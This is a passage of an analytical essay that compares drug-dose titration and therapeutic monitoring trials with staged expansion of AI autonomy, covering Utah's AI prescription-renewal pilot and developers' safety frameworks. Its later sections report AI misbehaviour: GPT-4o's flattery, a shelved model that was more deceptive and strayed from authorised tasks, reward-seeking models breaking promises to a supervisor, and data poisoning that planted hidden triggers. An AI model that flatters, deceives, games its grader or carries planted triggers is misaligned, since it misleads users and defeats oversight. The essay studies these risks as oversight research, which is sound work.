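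Tumours shrank substantially in 33.7% of the monitored group and 18.3% of the standard group. Median survival was 22 months in the monitored group and 16 months in the standard group, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The monitored patients received 19% more of the drug on average, yet had fewer severe side effects. Their doses ranged from 900 to 3,300 mg per square metre, so the standard dose was probably too high for some patients and much too low for others.

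Freeman, Saunders and colleagues (2016), in *Is monitoring of plasma 5-fluorouracil levels in metastatic / advanced colorectal cancer clinically effective?*, found no randomised trial other than Gamelin's. They note that Gamelin did not report how patients were randomised, and that most of the evidence comes from outdated regimens. Gamelin's patients received the drug over 8 hours, whereas the usual infusion now lasts about 46 hours. The average dose in the standard group stayed at 1,500 mg, so the trial compared individually adjusted doses with a fixed one. Doctors who raised the dose until mild side effects appeared might have achieved some of the same benefit without a blood test.

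The largest clear benefit from monitoring in a randomised trial was for infliximab, an antibody that reduces inflammation in arthritis, psoriasis and bowel disease. Infliximab does not have a narrow safety margin. Two Norwegian trials, NOR-DRUM A and B, compared regular blood tests with ordinary care. In NOR-DRUM A, patients were just starting the drug, and The Rheumatologist reports that 100 of 198 monitored patients went into remission, compared with 106 of 200 given ordinary care.

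*Effect of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring vs Standard Therapy During Maintenance Infliximab Therapy* (Syversen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) reports NOR-DRUM B, a trial of 458 patients who had been on infliximab for at least 30 weeks. They were randomly assigned to standard therapy or to monitoring with a target trough level of 3 to 8 mg/L. Over a year, 73.6% of the monitored group kept their disease under control, compared with 55.9% of the standard therapy group, a difference of about one patient in six. Adverse events were about equally common in both groups.

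Before the NOR-DRUM B results came out, Syversen had suggested a reason for the difference between the trials. According to Pullen (2021), in *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring May Offer Little Benefit to Patient Remission Rates*, she thought the high starting doses might leave monitoring little to improve. Later, the drug level can fall unnoticed, particularly if the patient's immune system makes antibodies against the drug. Blood tests in both trials checked for these antibodies, and in NOR-DRUM B doctors were advised to stop infliximab if there were too many. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from replacing a drug that was no longer working rather than from finding a better dose.

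The size of the benefit in NOR-DRUM B is less certain than its direction. Patients and doctors knew who was being monitored, and their shared judgement that the disease had worsened could count as a failure if it led to a major change in treatment, such as raising the infliximab dose because of symptoms. In the monitored group, a low blood level might already have led to a higher dose, which did not count as a failure.

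### Drugs that doctors would not leave unmonitored

Few doctors would agree to a trial in which half the patients took lithium without any blood tests. Trials are easiest to justify when doctors doubt that monitoring matters, and they doubt it less often for drugs with a known risk of severe poisoning. The disappointing trials are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if doctors stopped measuring lithium. The deaths among people who used lithium chloride as a salt substitute are better evidence, although they did not occur in a randomised trial.

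But doctors can be wrong about which patients need monitoring. The Lausanne investigators excluded pregnant women because guidelines recommended measuring their drug levels. EMPiRE randomised pregnant women and found no clear benefit from monitoring. If every ethics committee had treated the recommendation as settled, no one could have run the trial that showed how weak the evidence for it was.

Investigators can test parts of monitoring without leaving any patient unprotected. They can compare two target levels, as Gelenberg did with lithium, or frequent with infrequent blood tests. They could also hide the levels from the treating doctor while an independent pharmacist watches for dangerous readings. That design would test whether fine dose adjustment helps, but not whether checking for dangerous levels helps.

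Nieuwlaat and colleagues found 33 trials, across all drugs, that compared computer-assisted dosing with doctors' own judgement. Computer assistance improved measures of care, such as the share of levels in range, in 18 of the 30 trials that reported them. It improved patients' health in only 4 of the 19 that reported it. Seven trials involved theophylline or aminoglycosides. Three of these showed better control of blood levels, but none showed that patients fared better. Five of the seven had fewer than 100 patients, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

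### Choosing the first warfarin dose by genotype

A doctor who could predict the right dose would have less need to correct it. Warfarin is a good test of this idea because its margin is narrow and two genes account for much of the variation in the dose patients need. Three large trials had results that appear to conflict: COAG (Stephen Kimmel and colleagues, 2013), EU-PACT (Munir Pirmohamed and colleagues, 2013) and GIFT (Brian Gage and colleagues, 2017).

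| Trial | Patients | Comparison group's first doses | Main outcome | Genotype group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAG | 1,015 | Formula using age, body size and other clinical facts | Time in range over about four weeks | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| EU-PACT | 455 | Standard doses | Time in range over 12 weeks | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| GIFT | 1,597 | Formula using clinical facts | Major bleed, INR of 4 or more, new clot or death | 10.8% | 14.7% |

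The trials disagree partly because their comparison groups differed. In EU-PACT, the genotype group received doses from a formula that also used age and body size, while the other group received standard doses. Some of the genotype group's 7-point advantage may therefore have come from the formula rather than the genes. COAG used a formula for both groups, so it tested the effect of adding genotype alone, and it found no benefit on average.

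That average combined very different results. About 27% of the people in COAG were Black, and among them time in range was 35.2% with genotype-guided dosing and 43.5% without it. The test covered only gene variants that are common in people of European descent. It missed other CYP2C9 variants that also slow the removal of warfarin and are more common in people of African descent, so the formula may have recommended too high a dose for carriers. Almost everyone in EU-PACT was white, as were about nine in ten patients in GIFT.

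Among the other patients in COAG, genotype-guided dosing increased time in range by about 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. In GIFT, which also used a dosing formula in both groups, the increase was 3.4 points, so the two trials agree quite well for patients like these. GIFT was larger, and its main outcome included high INRs, which a better starting dose is most likely to prevent.

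The health benefit in GIFT is less certain than the main result suggests. Its patients were 65 or older and taking warfarin after a hip or knee replacement. An INR of 4 or more occurred in 56 patients in the genotype group and 77 in the other group. This accounts for most of the difference in the main result. Major bleeding occurred in 2 and 8 patients respectively, too few for a firm conclusion. Nobody died in either group.

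Knowing a patient's genotype can also help only for a limited time, because after a few weeks of INR tests the doctor knows how the patient responds to warfarin, whatever the reason. Genetic information is most useful when early dosing mistakes are dangerous or feedback is slow.

### Combining population data with one patient's blood test

Model-informed dosing uses software to combine what researchers know about earlier patients with measurements from the current one. *Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a successor to ordinary monitoring. For example, a patient might need an antibiotic by continuous infusion, with a target level of 20 mg/L.

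1. Population model. In earlier patients of similar age, weight and kidney function, the average clearance was 4 litres an hour, and it varied by about 30% from person to person.
2. First dose. The software multiplies the target by the average clearance and recommends 20 × 4, or 80 mg an hour.
3. Measurement. When the level has settled, a blood test shows 30 mg/L. Taken at face value, this means that the patient's clearance is 80 ÷ 30, or 2.67 litres an hour.
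4. Update. Single readings typically differ from the model's predictions by about 20%, because of laboratory error and short-term changes in the patient. The software therefore gives the reading a weight of 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.69, and the population average the rest. Working with logarithms, it estimates the clearance as 4 × (2.67 ÷ 4)^0.69, or about 3.0 litres an hour.
5. Next dose. The new rate is 20 × 3.0, or 60 mg an hour.

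A doctor who scaled the dose in proportion to the reading would have cut it to 53 mg an hour. If the next test shows 21.5 mg/L, the patient's two readings together get a weight of 0.82, and the recommended rate falls to about 58 mg an hour. This weighting protects the patient from large dose changes based on one odd result. But Mueller-Schoell and colleagues warn that with only one sample, the population average can outweigh what is unusual about the patient.

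The problem is worse if the doctor takes the sample early, because an early sample contains little information about clearance, as the earlier arithmetic on accumulation showed. Le and colleagues nevertheless consider it an advantage that the software doesn't need a steady-state level.

Suppose the patient's true clearance is only 2 litres an hour. After one normal half-life, the level is only 17% higher than the model predicts. With the same assumptions as before and a known volume of distribution, the software lowers its estimate of clearance by only about 9%. It then recommends 73 mg an hour, which would eventually raise the level above 36 mg/L, nearly double the target. An early reading is a reason to test again soon, because further samples would correct the estimate.

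The software also needs a model built from patients similar to the one being treated. Le and colleagues note, for example, that doctors cannot use a model built from newborns for an older child. COAG's results in Black patients show what can happen when a formula leaves out something that matters in one group.

Trials have not yet shown that computer-guided dosing reliably improves health. Polasek, Shakib and colleagues (2019) report in *Precision medicine technology hype or reality?* that researchers proposed it for anticoagulants in 1969 and for digoxin soon afterwards. In a 1973 digoxin trial of 42 patients, the computer predicted blood levels better, but poisoning and heart failure did not differ between the groups. Two of the antibiotic trials that Takahashi and colleagues pooled also used dosing software, and together they included 640 patients.

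Polasek and colleagues cite two trials of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, in which computer-guided dosing tended to cause fewer severe side effects without making treatment less effective. They suspect that journals publish the field's successes more readily than its failures. Le and colleagues expect AI to improve the predictions that guide dosing, but call for research on how well such systems work in practice.

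### When monitoring is worth its cost

A blood test can help only if the result leads to a different decision. In the Lausanne trial, doctors changed doses about as often without the levels as with them. In NOR-DRUM B, a test could show that the drug was disappearing from the blood before the patient felt worse, and the doctor could raise the dose with little risk. Monitoring is most useful when patients' levels differ widely on the same dose, symptoms come too late to guide treatment, and the level predicts something the doctor can change.

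A narrow margin makes dosing errors in either direction more harmful. In an invented example, if one test in 50 finds a dangerous level, and acting on it prevents harm in one such patient in 10, then preventing one case of harm takes 500 tests. That is probably worthwhile if the harm is permanent brain damage from lithium, but probably not if it is a few days of nausea.

Tests are likely to find more problems when something has changed, such as a new medicine, a different brand, worsening kidneys or an unexplained relapse. The paper on the Italian epilepsy trial also favoured testing selected patients over routinely testing everyone. Regular tests are still a sensible safety check for lithium, because its level can rise without warning. The evidence is much weaker for raising the dose of a patient who is well just because the level is below the range.

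## How AI systems are given more capability or autonomy in steps

In 2026 Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions, with a plan to increase its autonomy in steps that resemble titration. In the first stage, doctors check every renewal before it takes effect. In the second, which requires state approval, they are to check every renewal afterwards, and in the third only a sample. Companies that build the most advanced AI models also expand in stages, but they are often increasing something other than autonomy.

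### Capability, users and autonomy

A developer can raise a model's capability, which is what it can do at its best, by training a larger model or training the same one further. The developer can also let more people use the model, or raise its autonomy, which is what it may do without a person approving each action.

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions between February and November 2019, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. It waited about three months between releases and looked for signs of misuse. OpenAI had already trained the largest version before it released the smallest, so the schedule limited only public access.

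Adding users is more like giving the same dose to more patients. It makes rare faults easier to find, but it also means they occur more times. A fault that affects one conversation in a million will probably not appear in 10,000 test conversations, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion.

The three also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. It can withdraw autonomy within minutes by requiring approval again, although this doesn't undo what the system has already done. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), nobody can recall every copy.

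A single launch often increases capability, autonomy and the number of users together. If a developer releases a more capable model to every user on the same day and also lets it run commands on their computers, the developer may not know which change to undo if problems follow. Utah's pilot is easier to interpret because it mainly changes autonomy.

### Utah's three phases

Utah law lets a state office temporarily waive particular rules for an AI company. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up, and its system went live in January 2026. According to Medical Economics (2026), officials called it the first American programme in which an AI system may legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals.

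A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and what else the patient takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

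The phases appear in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed.

| Phase | Cases | What a physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

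The pilot raises the AI's autonomy in steps, but the AI does not titrate anyone's medicine, because it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set the results needed to pass. The state has since tightened one condition. Originally, 250 renewals of any kind were enough to move the whole pilot to the next phase, so renewals of allergy tablets could have counted towards freeing the AI to renew blood thinners. Each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals, and the state must still approve the move, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

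The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article says the company will check 10% of cases in phase 2, a much weaker check than the review of every case that the agreement requires. The initial 12-month term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

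### The first five months

According to Utah's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the referred cases needed a doctor.

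Some press reports instead give the agreement rate as 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, that is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians thought appropriate. The second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information.

For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first physician accepted about 655 of them, the second accepted about 43 more, and neither accepted the remaining 22 or so. Those 22 may still have been safe, since a physician may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal.

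The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement, because only the disputed cases had a second review. If a second physician had also checked the 655 undisputed renewals, they would probably have objected to some of those too. Suppose two physicians each independently objected to 9% of renewals. At least one would object to about 17%, and both would object to fewer than 1%. The agreement rate could therefore be about 83%, 91% or 99%, depending on whether a renewal counts as disputed when either physician objects, when one particular physician objects, or only when both do.

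Utah officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known it was missing. The state has begun an independent review.

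About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

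### The medical board's call to halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to look for side effects and new interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. Without that assessment, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

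The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal first. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the data.

This is a good answer for phase 1, but it does not address the board's objection to phase 2, when a patient may have the tablets before any doctor has seen the case. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

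Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he is concerned about blood thinners, for example, which become more dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Smith often finds after six months that a patient's circumstances have changed.

The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board's letter implies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering clinicians approve many requests from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber. Delays also leave some patients without medicine. But the memorandum concedes that a patient's full record matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.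 It recommended encouraging patients to share that record, but not requiring them to.

### Which drugs the AI may renew

Since the pilot began, the state has removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

The May memorandum also proposed new conditions for several drugs that stayed on the list. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and the case would go to a doctor if any answer was worrying. They would also see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that, with recent laboratory results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

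In March 2026, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* listed 190 medicines. It omitted warfarin, lithium and digoxin, which fits the state's claim that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. But it included levothyroxine, also a narrow-margin drug.

Renewing levothyroxine at the same dose cannot cause the overshoot that comes from raising a dose too fast, but it risks keeping a patient on a dose that no longer suits them. The software asks about overdue tests, which helps if the patient remembers correctly. Requiring a recent thyroid result on file before renewal would be more dependable than relying on the patient's answer.

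Lithium patients can still be in the pilot even though lithium isn't on the list. The list includes lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide and ibuprofen, all of which can raise the lithium level. Someone who has started lithium since their last lisinopril prescription could ask for a renewal, and their safety would depend on the software's check for interactions.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

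Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)^n

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 cases without a failure, reviewers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%.

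| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At an error rate of 1.2%, a service that handled 10,000 renewals a month would make 120 serious errors in that time. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error. If one serious error occurs, it takes about 47,000 cases.

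Phase 3 would reach such numbers slowly. After the first 1,250 cases, reviewers would need to check another 28,750. If they sampled 5% to 10% of renewals, the AI would have to issue about 290,000 to 575,000 before they reached that total, nearly all without a doctor's check. Patients' and pharmacists' reports of harm would add some information in the meantime, but people may not connect a bleed with a renewal two months earlier.

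The rule also assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, 250 cases with no detected errors are compatible with a serious-error rate of about 2.4%. The rule further assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged many of its referrals overcautious. If it does, the cautious version's record would be weaker evidence about the new version.

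Counting by group is an improvement, but a dangerous drug can still go unnoticed within a group. Doctronic lists 42 heart and blood pressure medicines. If the state treats them as one group, 250 renewals would average about six per drug.

The number 250 does not seem to come from a calculation of risk. A second Utah pilot, which renews psychiatric drugs, also has 250 requests checked beforehand and 1,000 afterwards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Checking 250 cases might be plenty for eye drops but is far too few for blood thinners, so it would be better to decide how often a serious error is tolerable for each group of drugs and calculate the number of cases from that.

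Still, phase 1 has an advantage over any drug trial, because a physician can see what the AI would do and stop it, while a doctor has to give a patient a higher dose to see its effect. Extending phase 1 to several thousand cases would take more of physicians' time and delay some of the benefit, but would put few patients at extra risk.

### What triggers a new test at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, usually increase capability in steps. Their safety frameworks therefore focus more on what a new model could do if someone misused it or people lost control of it than on how many errors it makes at a set task.

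Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The second version, from October 2024, required a full round of testing when a model had at least four times the effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested, or when six months of improvements by other means had accumulated. If Anthropic could not rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, it had to put stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model.

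In May 2025 Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Such caution is sensible when a result is ambiguous and the harm would be irreversible.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, made the decision to pause less dependent on test results. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall short, because a pause by one careful company might only give the lead to less careful ones. Instead, it publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the assessment.

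The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. New frontier models need testing before release. An existing model may need new testing if OpenAI changes how people can use it so much that the earlier assessment no longer applies, since new tools or permissions can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed.

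OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and meets other conditions.

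At both companies, the people who decide whether to take the next step also gain from taking it. Doctronic would gain from moving to phase 2, but it needs the state's approval. A fourfold increase in compute is a precise trigger for testing, but it doesn't determine how much the model's abilities change. Some dangerous abilities could change little over such an increase, and others a great deal.

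### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI has also defended releasing models in steps as a safety policy in itself. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to human-level AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, companies and governments time to see what the systems do and adapt, and lets developers learn from problems while the stakes are still fairly low. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had come to see advanced AI as a series of increasingly useful systems, whereas its caution over GPT-2 had reflected an older expectation of one sudden leap.

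The argument for frequent small releases is strongest for problems that testers did not think to look for, since millions of users try things that no test suite contains. It holds only if each release is a small step from the last and early problems are mild enough to survive. Critics can reply that public releases attract money and competitors, which shortens the time before the next step. Holding a model back doesn't necessarily make progress more gradual either, because the public experiences a larger jump if the company keeps improving its models in private before releasing one. So the argument supports frequent small releases over rare large ones, but does not show that the overall pace is safe.

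The policy partly worked when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The update had passed several smaller steps first. According to OpenAI's account the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the results of its automated tests were good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. One cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattering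 answers.

The rollback was quick almost entirely because of preparation and luck. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version, and the fault was obvious within days. Restoring the old model could not undo any bad decisions the flattery had already encouraged. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

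This was a better result than the rollback, because the tests stopped the model before its public release. It also shows that a release decision can depend on a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The two-month delay was short, but its length matters less than whether OpenAI removed the cause of the bad behaviour.

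### Letting an AI system earn autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a more formal scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), with five levels defined by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the AI helps on request. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the AI asks for advice, then someone who only approves important actions, and finally an observer who can do little more than stop the AI. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which a system may work, based on tests of that system in a particular setting.

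In this scheme, autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer could keep a very capable model at a low level of autonomy until there was evidence to support a higher one. The certificate would need to lapse when the developer substantially changed the model or its tools, because it would no longer accurately describe the system in use.

In everyday use, people grant autonomy much more informally. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding tool let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, so they seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, rather than simply ceasing to pay attention. But each user decides from their own experience, and a few hundred sessions without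 a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

Doctors earn autonomy as they train, which gives medicine its own model for doing the same with AI. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing system for medical AI with common standards of readiness. One long-term option that Utah officials have put to the medical board is a licence that would follow both federal evaluation and a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

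Utah's newer pilots already have stricter requirements for moving to the next stage than Doctronic's. Some of them let an AI system assess a patient and recommend a new treatment, such as a cream for mild acne. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. To move on, the system must handle hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops, which are the cases it must always refuse or pass to a person. Doctronic's 91% would fail that test and its 97% would pass, so the pilot's terms have to define how agreement is measured as well as the threshold. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a missed hard stop would still be compatible with a 1% miss rate.

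These pilots also have an automatic rollback. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, the AI's independent decisions are paused, every case returns to a physician, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. This applies even if nobody has established that the AI was the cause. A rule of this kind could have stopped the sixth dose in Rennes.

Other steps are coming quickly. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Starting each new task under full review would guard against this if the state applied the same rule to major changes in an existing system.

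### A legal limit on the pace

All of these schemes control the release or use of a model that already exists. The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in the US Congress, would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

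A limit on how fast AI capability may grow would resemble the compulsory wait between doses. It could give evaluators time to finish testing one model before the next arrived, and because it would bind competitors too, it would weaken the argument that a careful company gains nothing by pausing. It is hard to decide what to measure, however. Regulators can measure computing power fairly easily, but better training methods can raise capability without using more of it. Test scores reflect capability more directly, but they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and a developer could keep a model's score low without limiting its ability.

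In early December 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, long enough for developers to release several more generations of models.

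## Whether feedback from one step can guide the next for AI

A compulsory wait between AI models helps only if developers use it to learn something about how the next model will behave. Doctors can learn from the last dose because the next one is more of the same drug in the same patient, and because harm usually appears while there is still time to lower the dose. Giving an AI system more autonomy in one narrow task, as Utah's pilot does, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Making a general model more capable mostly fails to meet them, although its developers have some advantages that doctors lack.

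### One adjustable dose or a series of new drugs

When a doctor raises a patient's phenytoin from 300 to 330 mg a day, only the amount changes, so two earlier doses and their blood levels are enough to predict the effect of a third.

For autonomy in a narrow task, the rough equivalent of a dose is the share of decisions that take effect before a person checks them. A regulator can raise or lower this share while the software stays the same. But if the company updates the model partway through, it has to repeat at least some of the checks.

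For general capability, pretraining loss is the best candidate for a dose. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

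*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This closely resembles titration, with a measured dose, fixed steps and a condition for taking the next one.

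But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program or person scores the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on loss would have reflected very little of the progress in between.

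According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. A doctor would face a similar problem if a patient on a strict dose of one sedative could freely take another.

So each new model is like a drug that is only partly new, because successive models from one company share many methods and much of their data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on this resemblance when it argues from experience with earlier models that the current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (goals or behaviour that developers do not intend). The argument is reasonable, since pharmacologists also expect related drugs to have related side effects. But the report lists among its limitations the possibility that a model's abilities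 and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Whether the response is gradual and in one direction

Even for phenytoin, which has a steep curve, the blood level rises whenever the dose does. Removing human checks from a narrow task should have a similarly predictable effect. Suppose an AI system makes 20 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, and physicians catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check beforehand. Then 4 errors reach patients if physicians check every case, 12 if they check half, and 20 if they check none. The real relationship will be less regular, because physicians may pay less attention once the system is usually right, but fewer checks are unlikely to make patients safer.

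The evidence for general models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward instead of what users or developers want. They took snapshots from one training run of o3 and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

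Both copies were then given a coding task that made them choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor. With an early snapshot, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. With a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while that of other parties' preferences changed comparatively little.

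This looks like a dose-response curve, and a developer who took such measurements during training could have seen the problem growing. But the curve comes from a single run without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

Changing the mixture of training data can have a much stranger effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They then trained fresh copies of the model on 30,000 lists, a mix of these and ordinary lists written for other users, and asked the copies unrelated questions in Michael's name.

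| Share of lists from the German-speaking model | Answers in German when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. If every list comes with Michael's name, nothing in training particularly favors connecting the oddity in the numbers with the name. Adding lists with neither the name nor the oddity makes the connection stand out.

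The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. A model trained only on examples of cheating, with an instruction that invited it to cheat, gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, a rate similar to the untrained model's. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16%. A developer who found the undiluted data harmless and then diluted it as a precaution would have made the model worse, a problem doctors rarely face when they lower a dose that was already harmless.

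These were small models, and the bad behaviour appeared mainly when the prompt contained a trigger that the researchers had put into the training data. The "dose" was the share of bad examples, whereas Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training. The two results don't contradict each other, because more of the same training may have a gradual effect even though a new mixture has an unexpected one. A new generation of models usually involves both more training and a new mixture.

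### A jump on the hardest hacking test

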